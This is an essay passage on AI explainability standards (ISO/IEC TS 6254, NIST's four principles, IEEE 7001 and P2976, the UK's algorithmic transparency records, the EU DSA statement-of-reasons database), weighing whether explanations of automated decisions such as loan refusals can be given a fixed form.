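ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It offers guidance rather than a test that a system can pass or fail, and includes some useful definitions. TS 6254 gives separate names to the two meanings that Rudin gave "black box". A model that is too complicated to understand is an *opaque box*, and a secret one is a *closed box*. If Ana's lender hid its formula, the formula would be a closed box but not an opaque one.

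Other definitions will confuse people who haven't read them. In TS 6254, "outcomes" are the options the system chooses between, so approval and refusal are both outcomes, and Ana's refusal is the "decision". Most people would call her refusal the outcome of her application.

The definition of "explanation" matters more. It covers both a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a *justification*, which is enough to arrive at the decision but needn't have affected it. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful. ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for end users can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". The document is meant to help organisations comply with regulation, but a European lender that took this advice literally could break the GDPR. The EU's highest court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so the lender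 should give a rationale.

TS 6254 then describes what ten kinds of stakeholder want, from developers to regulators. A judge deciding whether to use a bail-risk program in future cases needs a different explanation from a judge deciding how far to rely on one score. Developers want to find faults, so an explanation that refers to the system's inner workings suits them. A loan applicant gets more from one that identifies inputs she can understand and control.

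The catalogue sorts methods into four families: empirical analysis, such as removing a component to see what gets worse; post-hoc methods; inherently interpretable models; and systems designed to produce something explanatory as they work, such as a rationale alongside each answer. The results can take six forms: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive. A lender can use the catalogue to narrow its options, but still has to choose among them. In February 2024 the engineers' association IEEE approved a similar guide, which covers types of method, the situations each one suits, and ways to evaluate them (IEEE, 2024).

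Britain's national standards body, BSI, makes bigger claims for TS 6254 in its press release *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025). It describes the document as a framework for "ensuring decisions can be clearly and meaningfully explained to those impacted", but guidance can't ensure this. BSI also cites IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit as evidence of the value of explainable AI, although ISO/IEC put fairness frameworks outside the document's scope.

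### Four principles

The American measurement institute NIST took a more general approach. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (*explanation*);
- make them understandable to the people they are for (*meaningful*);
- reflect correctly how it produced the output (*explanation accuracy*);
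- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough (*knowledge limits*).

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible reason satisfies it. The second requires, roughly, that the recipient can follow the explanation, and the third that it is faithful.

The fourth principle is less common in writing about explanations. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming a species. Ana's lender built its formula for incomes up to 6,000 euros and debts up to 30,000. An applicant who earns 20,000 euros a month and owes 60,000 would score at least 700, although the highest score the lender planned for is 650. Under this principle, the lender should pass the case to a person and explain why the formula doesn't apply.

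Phillips and colleagues state that one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist and that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. A weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why the forecasters issued it, but more detail could slow people down. They therefore leave the measure of accuracy flexible. This is sensible for an alert but gives a regulator little to enforce.

According to the report, no known system in 2021 could hold a two-way conversation about its own output. Language models now do this easily, and the harder problem is whether their answers are accurate.

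### Levels and labels

IEEE has tried to turn openness into something measurable. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, its standard 7001-2021 sets five levels of transparency for each category of stakeholder. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers everything from robot toys to loan software. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each runs from 0 (nothing) to 5. For robots, two of the scales look like this:

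| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
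| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For investigators each level includes the ones below it. For users it doesn't, so a robot with a "why" function doesn't need a manual.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a hospital robot could comply just by having a user manual. Winfield and colleagues admit that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and want manufacturers to report a level for every group, with evidence. In their example, a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals aims for level 3 for accident investigators, and explains that it goes no higher because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. With the reason written down, anyone who disagrees can see what the company left out and why.

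The assessor checks whether each feature is present, which is easy for a manual but harder for an explanation. The draft defines transparency as honest information, so a "why" function that invents reasons shouldn't count, but an assessor who only checks that the function responds would not notice. Level 4 for investigators has a similar difficulty. The coffee agent's program can log its goals and preferences, while an agent with a learned policy may have only numbers. The drafters also debated whether explanations were better than plain logs, since an explanation adds an interpretation, which can introduce errors.

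Another IEEE project, P2976, would define when a system can be called explainable. The original authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), promised requirements for "partially" and "fully or strongly" explainable systems, and an XML schema, which is a template of labelled fields that programs can read. One aim was to let engineers move AI systems from one implementation to another. The working group expected to finish in July 2024.

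In October 2025 a committee of IEEE (2025) recommended extending the P2976 project to the end of 2027 and modifying its authorisation. The new entry, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), still describes a project rather than a published standard. Its scope keeps the two classes but no longer mentions the schema. The working group's page, IEEE's *P2976 XAI*, still has the old title and the schema, so it is unclear whether the finished standard will include a schema.

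A schema alone would not help Ana much, because a valid file could give her debt a weight of −70 or +50, depending on which comparison group was used as the reference point. A compulsory field for that reference point would help more than the label "partially explainable".

### Public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) fixes the fields of a record about a tool, such as a program that a ministry uses to sort applications. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has one plain-language summary sheet for the general public (tier 1) and eight more sheets for specialists such as journalists and researchers (tier 2).

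*Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports that the standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2025 and that 125 records have been published. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* mentions a separate policy on exemptions, and other public bodies can take part voluntarily. Estonia has translated the standard and tried it out.

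Someone whose application a ministry's tool has flagged can learn from the record how the tool works in general, but not why it flagged her, and even the general explanation may lack detail. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) requires every record to have a whole number as its ID. In the following year's version, OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022), the field for the algorithm's main rules and criteria is optional free text. A program could reject a record with a faulty ID but would accept one that left out how the tool works. Organisations using the current template are instructed to complete every section, which closes this gap, but free text is still difficult to check.

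### A fixed form for millions of decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, because it prescribes what a platform must tell a person about a single decision. Suppose Omar posts a video about his broken headphones and a platform removes it. Under Article 17, the platform normally has to send him a *statement of reasons* with:

- the restriction, such as removal or lower visibility, and where relevant its territory and duration;
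- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on somebody's report;
- the use it made of automated means, where it used any;
- the law or the term of service that the video allegedly breaks, and why;
- how he can challenge the decision.

Most online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database stores much of each statement in coded fields, each with a fixed list of answers.

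In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the database's first 100 days. The eight largest social media platforms alone submitted 353 million records in that time, or about 41 every second. The whole database has since grown to billions of records.

A comparison of the records in the EU database with the platforms' transparency reports found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which didn't fully fit what they had to report. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 156 million statements in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Most decisions across the platforms were automated, but X reported using only non-automated methods. One of the most common reasons given was that content fell outside the scope of the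 platform's service, which would tell Omar little more than that the platform didn't want his video.

In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. All three studies cover the database's first few months, and the Commission has since revised some categories, so the rates of vague or inconsistent entries may have changed.

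The form lets a platform truthfully report that a program detected Omar's video without revealing which words or images triggered it. The public copy also leaves out personal data and the video itself, so an outsider can't judge whether the stated reason fits. The database is useful for finding odd patterns across a platform, such as a large company that claims never to use automation, but it is poor evidence that any particular reason is correct.

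### Why formats do not transfer

A removed post and a refused loan can share fields for the decision, its date and the right to appeal. They can't easily share the part that explains what the program did, because the pieces from which one can build an explanation differ between systems:

| System | Unit of explanation | Available formats | Check of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, such as Ana's | A feature and its points | The formula, factor weights, principal reasons, counterfactuals, sufficient reasons | Redo the arithmetic |
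| Tree ensemble | A feature, or a condition such as "debt above 10,000" | Factor weights, counterfactuals, anchors, exact rules | Rerun the model, or prove that a rule has no exceptions |
| Image classifier | A pixel, a patch or a visible part | Heat maps, similar images, altered images | Cover or change the part and rerun |
| Planning agent | A goal, a condition or an option | Factors from the goal-plan tree, contrastive answers | Compare with the stored plan, or change a condition and rerun |
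| Agent with a learned policy | A situation, an action or a type of reward | Reward differences, policy summaries, attributed intentions | Inspect the learned values, or test the agent in changed situations |
| Language model | A word, a passage or a written step | Highlighted passages, reasoning text, an account requested afterwards | Plant a hint, edit the text, and rerun many times |
| Several models and a person | A step or a handover | A log, trajectory attribution, a separate explanation for each part | Rerun the models from a chosen step, and compare the person's account with notes made at the time |

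The last row has a problem that the others don't, because a loan officer remembers a file they have already seen, whereas a developer can reset a model and run it again.

Numbers in different rows have no common unit. Ana's weights are in points, the hospital robot's are in reward, and those for Omar's refund are differences in log probability. Converting them all to percentages gives results that depend on the comparison group and can be hard to interpret. Compared with the average applicant, Ana's shortfall is 50% debt, 36% income and 14% length of residence. Compared with applicants who just pass, it is 154% income, −77% debt and 23% length of residence. Both sets add up to 100%, but few applicants would understand what 154% of a shortfall means.

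Many inputs also have no everyday meaning. Ana and her lender both use the word "debt", but the features of an image classifier that reads chest X-rays are the brightness values of pixels. A doctor can't use the fact that a pixel in row 112 contributed 0.002. A heat map groups pixels into regions, but the doctor still has to guess whether a bright region marks a shadow on the lung or a label the hospital put on the film. ISO/IEC note that a model's features may not even match what a user entered, because the data can pass through several stages of processing first. A developer could translate the features into words such as "irregular edge", but the translation could be wrong even if the weights are right.

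It can also be hard to say which system needs explaining. The three programs behind Omar's refund might come from three companies. The agent's operator could correctly write "the reviewer recommended refusal" on a form, and the reviewer's operator could write "the fraud score was high". Both forms would be complete, but neither would explain the score. A standard would have to define which programs an explanation must cover and require each supplier to pass on its part of the explanation.

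The recipients of an explanation also differ, even for a single system. Early expert systems had an obvious format for explanations, the chain of rules that led to the advice. Nunes and Jannach report that non-experts often found these chains hard to understand, so in many cases the chains served only for debugging.

The hardest obstacle to overcome is the lack of an agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. ISO/IEC define *behavioural accuracy* as the match between the results an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. The explanation in Rudin's race example would score well on that measure even though it misdescribes how the model works. IEEE 7001 mainly checks whether a function exists. Phillips and colleagues warn that measures of accuracy may not be universal. P2976 will have to address this question before "fully explainable" can mean much.

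Counterfactuals are a partial exception because they are easy to check. But the check shows only that the stated change would have altered the decision, not that it was the most useful change to mention.

### The case for a fixed form, and against it

Suppose a regulator required every lender to fill in the same form, with the data it used, the score, the pass mark, the reference group, a weight for each factor, and one counterfactual. A consumer group could then compare lenders and might find that one deducts twice as many points for debt as its competitors, which it couldn't learn from letters based on different methods.

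A program could also check the forms. If Ana's weights don't add up to the difference between 425 and 285, the form contains a mistake. The program can check this without access to the model, but it would need access to confirm that the average applicant scores 425. The inconsistencies in the platform database were found in much the same way, because every company had to answer the same questions.

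A fixed form also makes selective disclosure harder. If the form had a field for the reference group, a lender that wanted to keep debt off Ana's notice would have to leave the field blank, lie, or reveal which comparison it had used. A lie in a required field is easier to prosecute than an omission from a letter with no required contents.

The opponents also have a good case. People who fill in thousands of forms look for the entry that causes the least trouble, which may be a vague category on a platform or the nearest box on an American credit notice. A form can also make an honest person give a misleading answer. If the form has a field for "the main reason", Ana's lender has to choose between income and debt, although neither alone settles the refusal. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal without reading it, answering "partly" to a question about whether the decision was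 automated is technically correct but quite misleading.

A form designed for scorecards is harder to use for other systems. The developer of an image classifier would have to describe a heat map in words to fill in a field for "principal factors", and that description would be a guess. Supporters of the form can reply that this difficulty is useful, because a lender that can't fill it in honestly for a neural network might go back to a formula. Rudin would probably welcome that for high-stakes decisions. Switching to a readable model is less attractive in medical imaging if none detects the disease equally well.

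Openness also carries risks that a form can't remove. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together can expose a company's intellectual property, as three counterfactuals would for Ana's lender. The British government is still weighing the transparency of its records against security risks, including cyber threats.

### Between one form and none

One compromise is a shared core with attachments for particular kinds of system. Winfield and colleagues planned IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard, with general definitions that later standards for vehicles or healthcare would make more precise. For Ana and Omar, the core could contain the decision, the data used, the version of each system involved, the part a person played, and how to appeal. Ana's attachment would contain factor weights with their reference point, and Omar's would contain a log in a common structure, like the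 lists of roles and contents that researchers already use for agents.

The core is fairly safe to standardise because it consists of facts that an organisation can look up. Most of the explanation is in the attachments, where the disagreements are. A company might present a completed core as a full explanation, so the standard would have to state that the core alone is insufficient.

Layers, as in the British records and the Dutch draft guidance, deal with a different obstacle, the variety of recipients. A lender could give Ana two sentences in the first layer and the full calculation in the second, provided that both come from the same calculation. If a language model writes the first layer as a summary of the second, someone has to check that it hasn't changed the reasons. The lender still decides what goes in the first layer, and many people will read only that.

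A third possibility is to standardise how explanations are tested. Lenders could explain refusals however they liked, as long as their claims passed the test. A regulator could pick 200 of a lender's letters at random, enter each suggested change into the model, and see whether it produces an approval. If all 200 pass, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the lender's letters would fail. This would catch false advice in any wording, but lenders would have to keep the exact version of the model that made the decisions and give the regulator access to it.

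Such a test can't detect what a letter leaves out, and it is difficult to design one for lists of reasons. Suppose the regulator replaces each named factor with the average applicant's value and counts the reason as genuine if the refusal turns into an approval. Ana's debt passes, because with the average debt of 5,000 euros she would have scored 355. Her income fails, because with the average income of 3,000 euros a month she would have scored only 335, even though an income of 3,300 would have got her the loan. If the regulator instead let each factor take any value that occurs among applicants, income and debt would both pass and length of residence would fail. The regulator would have to decide what it means by a reason before it could choose between these tests.
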